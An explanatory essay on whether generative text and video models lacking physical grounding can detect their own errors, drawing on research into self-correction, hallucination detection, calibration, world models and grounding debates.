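# Can generative models without physical grounding reliably detect their own errors?

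## What it means for a model to detect its own errors

A generative model is a computer program trained to produce new text, images or video that resembles its training data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which produce text. Video generators such as Google's Veo turn a written description into a short clip. Most of what these systems produce is fluent, but some is false or shows events that could not happen. Researchers disagree about whether the models can catch such mistakes themselves, and in particular whether a model can do so if it has never handled or measured anything physical.

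In *Principia*, a set of physics tests for video models, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) show a generated clip in which two blocks of different mass start together down identical ramps and reach the bottom at different times. A block sliding down a ramp of angle θ with friction coefficient μ accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This acceleration does not depend on mass, so the blocks should arrive together. Each block's motion looks fine on its own, so a viewer can see the error only by comparing the two.

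In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

To notice the error in the ramp video, a generator would have to track both blocks through its own clip, time them, and apply the rule that mass makes no difference. It would need no other facts about the blocks, provided the prompt makes clear that the ramps have the same surface (if one were greased, unequal times would be correct). To notice a wrong birthday, the model needs a record of the date or, failing that, some sign that it has no such record, because no rule yields a person's date of birth and nothing about the sentence "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" looks wrong.

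### How the two kinds of generator work

A language model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and represents each as a vector, a long list of numbers. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. During training, the program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", many dates have some probability, and the program picks one.

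A video diffusion model works by removing noise. *LuxDiT* (2025), a system for estimating lighting, sets out the standard recipe. In training, the program takes a real clip x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

As the step t rises, ᾱ_t falls, so early steps leave the clip nearly clean and late steps leave almost pure noise. The network learns to recover what the noise has hidden, in many versions by predicting the noise ε. To generate a video, the program starts from noise alone and runs the process backwards over a fixed number of steps. *Denoise to Track* (2025) describes how the prompt guides each step. Most current systems do this on a compressed version of the clip and decode the result into frames at the end. They also process all the frames together, as *AttentionBender* (2026) explains, so the two sliding blocks take shape across the whole clip at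 once. The procedure has no prescribed step for calculating an acceleration or an arrival time.

Neither the language model nor the diffusion model has a separate test of truth. Training scores the language model on predicting the next token and the diffusion model on recovering the clean clip. True sentences and motion that obeys physical laws are common in the training data, so both scores indirectly favour them, which partly explains why the output is right as often as it is. The scores also favour falsehoods that are common in the data. Some chatbots write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which can include a check, but the same token-by-token procedure produces that check. The result of an external check, such as running a program, putting a proof through a proof checker or taking a measurement, does not depend on the generator's own judgement.

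None of this settles whether models can detect their errors, because a network's internal numbers could well carry information about truth even if no step in the procedure uses it.

### Detection, location and repair

A model could detect that an output is wrong without being able to locate the mistake, let alone fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) defines these three tasks for worked solutions to maths problems. Detection means predicting whether the solution is correct, location means naming the first wrong step, and repair means producing a new solution that reaches the known answer.

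Li tested three older models on school-level word problems and found that detecting errors and repairing them did not always go together. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong, but repaired only 45 of them when Li asked it to check and correct its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised just 15 of its 148 wrong solutions but repaired 43. Li attributes such repairs to the model solving the problem afresh and sometimes reaching the right answer by accident, without identifying a mistake. These models are well out of date, so the figures are no guide to current ones. Still, whether a model repairs an error is poor evidence of whether it detected the error.

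In video, an error's location can be hard even to define. Each block in the ramp clip moves correctly by itself. The error is in how the blocks move relative to each other, and it may not be visible in any single frame.

Self-correction means finding and repairing an error in one's own output. Researchers call it intrinsic when the model gets no outside information, and *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) calls it extrinsic when other models or tools supply feedback. Many practical uses need only detection, such as discarding bad clips or passing doubtful answers to a person.

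### What counts as "self"

People use "self-detection" for at least three arrangements, and good results with one of them do not carry over to the others.

One way to detect errors is to read a signal inside the generator. While a language model writes, it computes token probabilities and intermediate vectors called hidden states, which a detector can check for signs of error. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of false text, notes that methods based on hidden states need full access to the model, which rules out most commercial systems that outsiders reach only through an online interface. A video diffusion model offers a comparable signal. A researcher adds noise to a finished clip, has the model predict that noise, and measures how far off the prediction is. This error, called the residual, roughly indicates how typical the clip is of the model's training data. These signals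 come from the generator, but someone has to interpret them. Often a researcher trains a small classifier on outputs that people have already labelled true or false, in which case the knowledge of which outputs are true comes from outside the generator.

Another method is to show the model its own output and ask whether it contains a mistake. A variant asks the original question several times and compares the answers. Three different dates for the birthday cannot all be right, so at least two are wrong, and the comparison shows this without any outside record. If DeepSeek-V3 had answered 3 July every time, the comparison would not have revealed an error. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this failure being "confidently wrong" and attributes it to falsehoods the model learned in training. A pure video generator cannot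 review its work in this way because it outputs only frames.

In the last arrangement, a different model, called the judge, checks the output. For video, the judge is usually a vision-language model, which takes in images or video together with text and answers in text. This is "self"-detection only in the loose sense that no person or measurement is involved. A judge trained on much the same data as the generator may have the same gaps.

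### World models and grounding

Much of the dispute is about whether a generator has anything to check its output against. Such a reference is usually called a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system can use to predict what would happen. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* gives the example of a generated dog that loses its collar as it runs behind a love seat. A system that kept a running record of the scene would have had the collar in that record and could have checked its output against it.

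Beyond this rough idea, usage varies. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and distinguishes researchers who mainly want a system to interpret the present situation from those who mainly want forecasts. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) set a weaker requirement than either group. They say a network contains a world model if a simple function can read a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity, and if that state was not already just as easy to read from the input. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network holds the robot's position on a floor plan but does not have to work out what would happen if the robot turned left.

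That is a sensible minimum for experiments, but detecting an error in the ramp video requires more. A network could represent exactly where both blocks are in every frame without representing where they should be. Even a network with the right expectation detects no error until some process compares that expectation with the output.

Grounding is a link between a model's internal states and the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of the word, including the link between a word and the thing it refers to, between a word and sensory experience, and between an expression and entries in a database. They argue that a language model can achieve reference without a body or a camera. Their argument is about meaning, and a model that refers to blocks correctly might still get their motion wrong. For checking output against the physical world, it is more useful to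 consider what contact the model has had with that world. It helps to distinguish four degrees of contact.

The lowest level of physical grounding is recorded images or video. In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues rank learners by how much of the world they experience. They expected that a model with endless hours of video would still fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee. Such a model has never thrown a plate and cannot test a guess by acting. The example may be out of date, since a chatbot can learn the answer from text, but learning by watching still differs from learning by trying.

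The next level is interaction with a simulator, where a system can push a virtual block and observe the result. Bisk and colleagues put virtual and real environments on the same level, but separating them is better for error detection because a simulator returns only the physics its makers built into it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers must validate a simulator's physics, contact and timing against physical outcomes, and that a realistic appearance does not establish their accuracy.

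Acting in the physical world removes that dependence, because a robot that pushes a real block meets real friction. But the system cannot check its prediction unless something records where the block ended up, so the highest degree of grounding is measured outcomes. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes this in its definition of grounding, which requires a testable match between a model's predictions and measurable properties. A system can have a higher degree of grounding without having every lower one. For example, a weather model can learn from decades of measurements without acting on anything.

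A video generator has the first degree of grounding. A text-only model has none of the four, although its training text is full of people's reports of what they saw and measured. Most products are not purely text-only, and Coelho Mollo and Millière already counted GPT-4 among the models trained on images as well as text. "Ungrounded" is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone making a claim about ungrounded models needs to specify which kind of contact with the world the models lack.

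### What "reliable" means

Two numbers describe how well a detector sorts outputs into faulty and sound. Recall is the share of faulty outputs that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. Both are needed, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall but also a false alarm rate of 100%. Li's detection figures cover only wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's 82% might reflect an ability to recognize errors or just a tendency to answer "incorrect".

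Most detectors produce a score, and the user chooses a cutoff. A stricter cutoff catches more errors but raises more false alarms. AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all cutoffs. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random correct output above a random faulty one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same detector can score very differently on different kinds of error. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), classifiers that read hidden states reached an AUC of about 0.91 to 0.93 on errors where the model was not drawing on stored knowledge. They did far worse on errors where it was, and on those errors, methods based on token uncertainty or the fame of the subject scored 0.48 to 0.49, about chance.

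Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty are correct. Calibration is useful, but a model can have it without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that a model can satisfy their measure of calibration by giving every possible string the same probability, with no knowledge of the language.

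To judge how far to trust an output that has passed the check, a user needs to know the detector's recall, its false alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of outputs that were faulty to begin with. Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate screens 1,000 outputs from a generator that rarely makes errors and 1,000 from one that often does.

| | Careful generator (50 faulty) | Careless generator (800 faulty) |
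|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 45 | 720 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 95 | 20 |
| Faulty outputs passed | 5 | 80 |
| Sound outputs passed | 855 | 180 |
| Share of passed outputs that are faulty | 0.6% | 31% |

For the generator that rarely errs, almost all unflagged outputs are sound, but about two in three flags are false alarms. For the one that errs often, nearly all flags are correct, but almost a third of unflagged outputs are faulty. In general, if b is the base rate of errors, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, the faulty share of unflagged outputs is b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]. AUC does not depend on b, so a high AUC alone cannot show that unflagged outputs are reliable.

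The example also assumes that recall stays the same when the generator changes, which is generous. Li suspects that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem rather than making an arithmetic mistake. The evidence is thin, because the models classified their own mistakes and the strongest model made only 30. If Li is right, testing a detector on a weak generator's errors will overstate how well it works on a stronger generator's.

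## The case that ungrounded models cannot check their own output

Critics have given several reasons to doubt that an ungrounded model can catch its own errors, although most of them were writing about meaning or intelligence in general. Combined, their claims give the following argument:

1. An error is a mismatch between an output and the world.
2. To notice a mismatch, a system must compare the output with some standard other than the output itself.
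3. For physical matters, that standard is a world model.
4. Training on text or recorded video teaches a model which words or pixels tend to occur together, and does not give it a world model.
5. So a model trained this way will not notice its physical errors.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny, with one refinement. A generated clip does not depict an actual event, so the ramp video in *Principia* conflicts with what could happen rather than with something that did happen. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* also raises the worry behind premise 2. It argues that judgement normally relates a mind to the world, whereas a language model's verdict relates only a prompt to a probability distribution. Most of the dispute is about premises 3 and 4.

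### Chess without a board

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues for premise 4 in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He defines a world model as a lasting, stable internal record of some set of things that changes when they change. This definition is stricter than Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's. An ant has a world model when it tracks its position as it wanders and then walks straight home. A video game has one when it stores each character's location. Language models, in his account, extract correlations between bits of language and keep no such record.

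Marcus's main example is chess, because its rules are fixed and the training data probably include both the rules and millions of games. A model can get through the opening by copying, since only 20 positions are possible after White's first move. By the middle of the game there are billions, and Marcus reports that language models start to make illegal moves at that stage. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it tried to make that move in a game that a reader sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to play an illegal move after four moves in one game and six in another.

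Those tests are from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since, but they apparently still make illegal moves. The blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) reports illegal moves by current models on ChessBench, a benchmark of chess play. This is thin evidence, because the language model Claude wrote the post's summary.

Marcus himself played noughts and crosses against xAI's Grok 3, with y's and z's in place of the usual letters, and won in four moves. Grok failed to detect his line of three and kept playing.

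These failures show that the models do not reliably use a record of the board, though they may still have one. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* argues that people do not have tidy world models either, only messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well. On that view, a system can make an absurd mistake and still have a partial world model. *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (Broersen, 2025) grants that chatbots may have knowledge but argues that they do not base their conversation on it, and that more data and training will not change this.

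Marcus and Broersen are both pessimists, but their accounts have different consequences for error detection. If ChatGPT has no record of the board, asking it to review the queen's move will not help. If it has the record but fails to use it while playing, asking it separately whether the queen's path is clear might reveal the mistake. An illegal move alone is consistent with either account.

Even when researchers find something like a world model inside a network, Marcus doubts that it is good enough. In *Muddles about models*, he cites Ernest Davis's point that one language model's representation of places on Earth ran in a straight line from longitude −180 to 180 and did not join up at the ends. Places at 179° east and 179° west are two degrees apart, but 358 degrees apart on that line. A model that checked a claimed distance across the Pacific against this representation could reject a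 correct answer.

### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta before founding the company AMI Labs, gives a different reason for pessimism. Every token that a language model writes is a chance to go wrong. AI Scroll's *The Man Who Raised $1 Billion*, an unsigned article, gives his formula. If the chance of an error at each step is e, the share of n-step outputs with no error is:

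(1 − e)^n

If each step is 99% accurate (e = 0.01), about 37% of 100-step outputs are free of error (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). For 1,000 steps, the figure is about 0.004%, or one output in 23,000. Increasing the accuracy to 99.9% per step raises the 1,000-step figure to about 37%.

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent and are never repaired. Both assumptions matter a lot. At 99% accuracy, a 100-step output contains one error on average. If errors cluster so that each faulty output contains ten, 90% of outputs are free of error. Similarly, if a check after each step catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and about 90% of 100-step outputs are free of error.

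The formula is a poor argument for the conclusion in step 5 because it assumes that the model does not catch its mistakes, so it cannot be evidence that the model cannot catch them. It does show how much damage undetected errors would do in long outputs.

LeCun also makes an exception that is hard to reconcile with the formula. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports him saying in a 2026 interview that language models do work for coding and maths, because manipulating symbols is itself the basis of reasoning in those fields. But the formula applies to programs and proofs too, and these can run to thousands of tokens. Either the error rate per token is extremely low in these fields or something repairs the errors. Code and maths are also the fields where external checks are easiest to get.

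For video, the formula fits generators that work frame by frame better than diffusion models that process all their frames together, which do not commit to the first frame before starting the second. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates worlds that a user can move around in, works frame by frame. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* argues that such a system has no ground truth to check against. A person who misjudges a room can look again, but Genie 3 has only its earlier frames and the user's last action, so it builds on its own mistakes. This is premise 2 applied to video, and it holds only if nothing outside the generator keeps track of the scene. The article suggests using a physics engine and a game engine to keep track of it.

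### Predicting what matters

LeCun's wider argument is about premise 3. He told Gamble that a system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions to act intelligently, and that language models are "completely incapable" of this. He made the same argument in a talk reported by Brown University (2026), describing a world model as something that predicts the state of the world after an action and so makes planning possible. Such predictions could also be used to detect errors. If a system expects the two blocks to reach the bottom of their ramps together, a clip in which they do not will conflict with that expectation.

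LeCun does not think that generating video is the way to get such a model. If someone balances a pen upright on their hand and lets go, anyone can predict that it will fall, but nobody can predict in which direction, let alone the exact value of every pixel in the next frame. A model that must predict every pixel therefore uses capacity on details that cannot be predicted. He says he tried this approach for about ten years and essentially failed.

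His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network converts the video into an abstract representation, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels, and makes its predictions within that representation. Training pushes the network to leave out whatever it cannot predict. Ideally, the representation would record that the pen falls but not in which direction. The drawback is that the system may not be able to turn its prediction back into a realistic picture.

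French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports LeCun's claim that AMI Labs' V-JEPA models, which learn from video in this way, can already flag physically impossible events. He has a commercial interest in the claim, since AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to develop the approach (Gamble's firm is one of the investors). If he is right, premise 4 is false as it stands, because a model can learn enough from recorded video to notice some physical errors without touching anything. LeCun objects to video generators because they learn to reproduce every detail, so a narrower premise 4 would have to be limited to models that learn that way.

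His complaint about text is partly about quantity, and it has the same limit. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye has roughly a million optic nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second. The total is about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. This is a reason to train on video as well as text, but not to think that a video model lacks the necessary data.

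### Words explained by other words

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, makes an older argument about text alone. He asks how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. His example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one unfamiliar string of characters with others, so the learner never reaches a meaning. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher the Chinese, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language.

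His solution is to tie the basic words to the senses. A person who sees horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on the eye, which are enough to tell one horse from another. To recognise something as a horse, the person also needs a filtered version that keeps only the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The word "horse" names that category, and people can then define further words using the ones they have already grounded.

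Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He did not regard neural networks as symbol systems, and he suggested using them to learn the features of a horse. His argument still fits a language model trained only on text, since such a model learns words only from their relations to other words. It fits a video generator much less well, because Harnad asks for a link to sensory input, and recorded images supply at least the raw material for one. His argument therefore supports premise 4 for text but gives little support to the part about video.

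Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a similar case about language models. They define form as the visible or audible side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to convey. Training text contains the expressions but not what speakers use them to convey, so they conclude that a model trained on form alone cannot learn the relation.

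"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies and eventually cuts the cable to impersonate B. It does well with small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, the octopus cannot build one, because it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It answers "Cool idea, great job!", since B often said that. When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help.

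Bender and Koller's claim is about what form can teach in principle. A modern chatbot would give better advice than the octopus because it has read far more than two people's messages, including a good deal about bears, but this does not refute them. Their claim is also about meaning rather than truth, and they warn readers not to confuse what a speaker means with what is the case, since speakers can be mistaken or lie. Their argument supports step 5 only with the added premise that a system without meaning cannot detect falsehood, which is doubtful for at least some errors. If A wrote that the catapult's rope was two metres long and later that it was three, the octopus could notice that the numbers differ without knowing what a rope is.

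Their other example is a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any examples of what the programs output. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. A computer can easily supply the missing outputs by running the programs. This would give the model a link between code and what the code does, without a camera or a robot arm.

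### Knowledge from other people

The sociologist Harry Collins and his co-authors think language models lack a social life. *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (Collins, Thorne and colleagues, 2026) sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to the sources of the models' information. Three of the 13 are failures of reflexivity. According to Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, people assess their own expertise before they make a claim, but language models do not.

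Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes a "classroom sensibility" that people develop from an early age, a feel for whether information is reliable, when the evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. Language models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for doing so. DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday are an example.

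Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they all decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper struck them as typical of cranks who reject relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another in small groups, and that language models have no access to those conversations. The physicists used a social standard and did not test the professor's claim on a detector, which counts against premise 3 if that premise means that people always check physical claims against a model of the physical world.

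Another of their cases supports premise 4 better. In the early days of one type of gas laser, scientists who worked from the circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which turned out to be essential, though scientists could follow the practice without knowing why it worked. Written explanations came later, so a model trained on the literature of the time would have had no reason to flag the faulty design.

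Collins and Thorne accept that the gap closes once people write the knowledge down. When they asked a panel of language models whether vaccines cause autism, every model said no. They credit such successes to what people have written or to developers' manual corrections, not to better reasoning. This is hard to test, because better reasoning would also produce fewer errors. Their best attempt was a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing between three doors. People and language models gave starkly different answers, though the researchers expect the difference to disappear in time. If they are right, self-checking is weakest on new or unwritten knowledge and much better on settled science, including the physics of blocks on ramps.

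### A check that shares the error's source

Another objection to self-checking applies beyond physics. If a model gave a wrong answer because its training data were wrong or incomplete, the same flaws affect its review of that answer. Financial Express compares this to asking a ruler to calibrate itself, in an article on Vishal and Varin Sikka's argument that some tasks need more computation than a model can perform in one response.

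The comparison fits only some errors. Measuring repeatedly with a ruler that has stretched evenly will never reveal the fault, just as asking a model the same question again won't expose a falsehood it repeats every time. If the ruler's marks are uneven, however, the same pencil may measure 14 centimetres at one end and 15 at the other, and the difference reveals a fault, as DeepSeek-V3's three different dates did.

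The effect of a source of error that the generator and checker share depends on how many errors come from it. Suppose a generator makes 100 errors. A checker that catches 90% of them lets 10 through. If half the errors come from gaps that the checker shares, and it catches none of those but 90% of the rest, it lets 55 through. A test that included only errors from other causes would still show a 90% catch rate, which would wrongly suggest that only 10 errors get through.

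A second model is not necessarily an independent checker. A researcher quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *AI’s Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse* says that language-model agents agree with each other's opinions very easily. Tools such as a calculator are independent, but Financial Express points out that the model still has to decide when to use them, and a model that does not recognise its limits may not use them. A developer can avoid that problem by running the external check on every output.

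This objection strengthens premise 2. The standard must be separate from the output and also free of whatever caused the error. A world model inside the generator might not meet the second requirement. A generator that had learned that heavier blocks slide faster could produce the faulty ramp clip, check it against its world model and detect no error.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The critics' arguments involve three different requirements: physical grounding, a world model, and a check that is independent of the generator. Millière and Buckner treat grounding and world models as separate questions in *Do Large Language Models Have an Internal Understanding of the World?*, and independence is a third. A system can meet any one of these without meeting the others.

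| System | Physical grounding | World model | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program that tests a language model's moves for legality | No | Yes, of the board | Yes |
| Pair of sensors that time two real blocks at the foot of their ramps | Yes, by measurement | No | Yes |
| Robot that predicts where a block will stop, then looks with the same faulty camera | Yes, by action | Yes | No |

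One example from Marcus's own side of the debate is a chess program that Alan Turing designed in 1949. It updated its record of the board after every move, with no contact with the physical world. Marcus proposes a similar remedy for language models. He wants people to program some of the rules of the world into AI systems, according to Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025). So even if he is right that language models have no world model, they may not need a body or a camera to get one.

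Premise 3 is also too strong, because some physical errors can be detected from statistics alone. Marcus describes an upside-down puppy that ChatGPT drew with five legs, and he says the model has no way to make sure its picture fits what is normal for a dog. But what is normal for a dog is a matter of statistics, and he agrees that these models learn correlations. A system with data only on how often dogs have five legs could flag the picture as odd, provided something prompted it to compare the picture with that data. The error in the ramp clip is harder to detect this way, since neither block's motion is unusual on its own.

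Researchers can test premise 4, for instance by trying to recover a street map from a network trained on taxi routes. Even if the premise is true, step 5 follows only for a generator working alone, and only for errors that look typical and don't contradict the model's other output.

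## The opposing views: scale and training, or a check from outside, can do the job

Some opponents of this argument reject premise 4 because they think a model has to learn how the world works to predict text or video well. Others agree that language models are bad judges of their own work, but they don't think the remedy requires contact with the physical world and would have a separate program do the judging.

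### From prediction to a world model

The case against premise 4 starts with the source of the training data. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare learning from text to building a theory of gravity by measuring the moon's movement, which gravity produces. Similarly, people's concepts produced the text on the internet, so a model that learns to predict the text may recover some of those concepts.

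The same reasoning applies to the ramp video. Gravity and friction determine how the block slides in every real clip. No training set covers every slope, surface and camera angle, so memorising clips helps little in predicting new ones. A network that represents slope and friction, even roughly, will predict new clips better than one that does not, and training keeps whatever improves prediction. With enough data, a large enough network should therefore end up representing slope and friction.

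The last step is the weak one, because training keeps whatever improves prediction on the training data, and that may be a rule of thumb that only works there. If the heavy objects in the training clips also tend to be the smooth ones, "heavy things slide faster" will predict well, and training may never replace it with a better rule.

Piantadosi and Hill warn against guessing what a learner cannot recover from limited data. They cite work from 1980 that reconstructed the geometry of a system with several changing quantities from a record of only one of them. For example, a list of a pendulum's angles also reveals its speed, because the angle changes more from one entry to the next when the pendulum moves faster. They also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It had never been shown a zinc ion, but it often arranged the parts of a protein correctly around the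 place where one belongs.

### Video generators as simulators

The best-known version of this view for video is OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), which introduced the video generator Sora. OpenAI generated the same clips at several stages of training, and the clips improved markedly with more computing power. Sora could often keep track of people and objects that left the frame or went behind something. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man who ate a burger left bite marks. OpenAI had not built in any rules about objects or three-dimensional space, and it called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale". It concluded that further scaling was a promising path to simulators of the physical world.

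OpenAI also admitted that Sora did not model shattering glass accurately and that food in its videos did not always change when someone ate it. It published no success rates, so readers could not tell how often the bite marks appeared.

Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the company's own generator, Veo 3, on 62 tasks for which it had no specific training. For each task, the researchers supplied an opening image and a written instruction, generated 12 clips and judged for themselves which ones succeeded.

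| Task | Successful clips out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Camera zooms in on a person, then returns to an unchanged scene | 12 |
| Glass sphere rolls through a room and bends the light correctly | 11 |
| Rock behaves correctly in water when a hand lets go | 10 |
| Silk scarf drapes over a vase | 8 |
| Bottle cap behaves correctly in water when a hand lets go | 7 |
| Objects fall correctly on Earth | 6 |
| Objects fall correctly on the moon | 6 |
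| Material reacts correctly to a lit gas burner | 3 |

These rates are rough because each task had only 12 clips. They also depend on how strict the judge is. In another task, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person got it out with a tool in 11 of the 12 clips, but in 10 of those 11, something passed through the glass.

Wiedemer and colleagues ran larger tests on mazes, where a program checked whether the path crossed a wall. On 5×5 grids, Veo 3 found a valid path within ten attempts for 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released only a few months earlier. This is strong evidence of rapid progress, but a success rate of about one in seven per attempt would be enough to reach 78% if all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent. The program identified the valid path among Veo 3's attempts. Veo 3 also tends to keep animating after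 it has completed a task, so Wiedemer and colleagues report results separately for the best frame and the last frame, and note that the best frame isn't known in advance.

Veo 3 did worse than chance on visual analogies that required reflecting or rotating an object, which suggests a consistent bias that comparing several attempts would not reveal.

Wiedemer and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, because results depend heavily on the prompt. In one symmetry test, the best and worst prompts differed by 64 percentage points. That is a fair point about ability, but a person deciding whether to trust a clip needs to know how often clips like it are wrong, including those from poor prompts. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* They found Veo 3 promising on short, local motion but weak on long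 chains of cause and effect and on strict geometry, and concluded that video models are "not yet reliable" reasoners on their own.

Google has since made stronger claims. Google DeepMind advertises its 2026 video model, Gemini Omni, as having "an intuitive understanding of forces like gravity, kinetic energy, and fluid dynamics", illustrating this with a marble rolling along a track. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* says the model "reasons about what should happen next". eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that world models are taking AI "from predicting text to simulating reality". In *See what 5 builders are making with Gemini Omni*, a post on Google's blog, Lanquist (2026) attributes the model's more realistic output to its grasp of physics.

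These are the maker's own claims, and the product page gives no physics measurements to support them. They also concern generating video, not noticing when a finished clip is wrong.

### Meaning without a body

Piantadosi and Hill also answer the critics' philosophical argument. Bender and Koller's octopus fails because it has never encountered the things that words refer to, and Piantadosi and Hill think this argument gives reference too large a role in meaning. Their example is the postage stamp. If a country made its stamps out of clear glass or replaced them with barcodes, people would still recognise them as stamps, because the concept depends on how it relates to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this a concept's conceptual role. On this view, reference is one part of that role, and some concepts lack it.

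Piantadosi and Hill give the physical example of f = ma, an equation most people can use without being able to say what force or mass ultimately is. A language model that has learned how such quantities relate could work out in words that the two blocks should arrive together, since gravity and friction both increase in proportion to mass. Whether a particular model has learned this is a question about its internal states. Piantadosi and Hill say nobody can settle that question from the model's architecture or training data, but Premise 4 relies on that kind of inference.

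*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related reply by Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having encountered either, because they belong to a community that has long used those names. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit this ability. On the wider question, about half of the language processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

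Conceptual role helps less with Adam Kalai's birthday, since hundreds of dates fit equally well with everything else a model might know about him. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general objection that any number of sets of ideas can be internally consistent, so something else has to determine which set fits the actual world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly accepts that even theories that locate meaning in inference require some interaction with the world.

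Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can represent things in the world without a body or a camera if it meets two conditions. The first is a causal connection to those things, which can pass through other people. Most people have never handled enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it, and training text connects a model to uranium in much the same way.

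The second condition is a history of learning that gives the model a task it can fail. Predicting the next token seems inadequate because it sets a standard only for text. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) a better candidate. In RLHF, people rank a model's answers, partly by truthfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and the language model is then trained to score well with that network. After this training, a false answer is a failure by the standard that shaped the model. Examples in a prompt can set a similar standard, but only while the prompt lasts.

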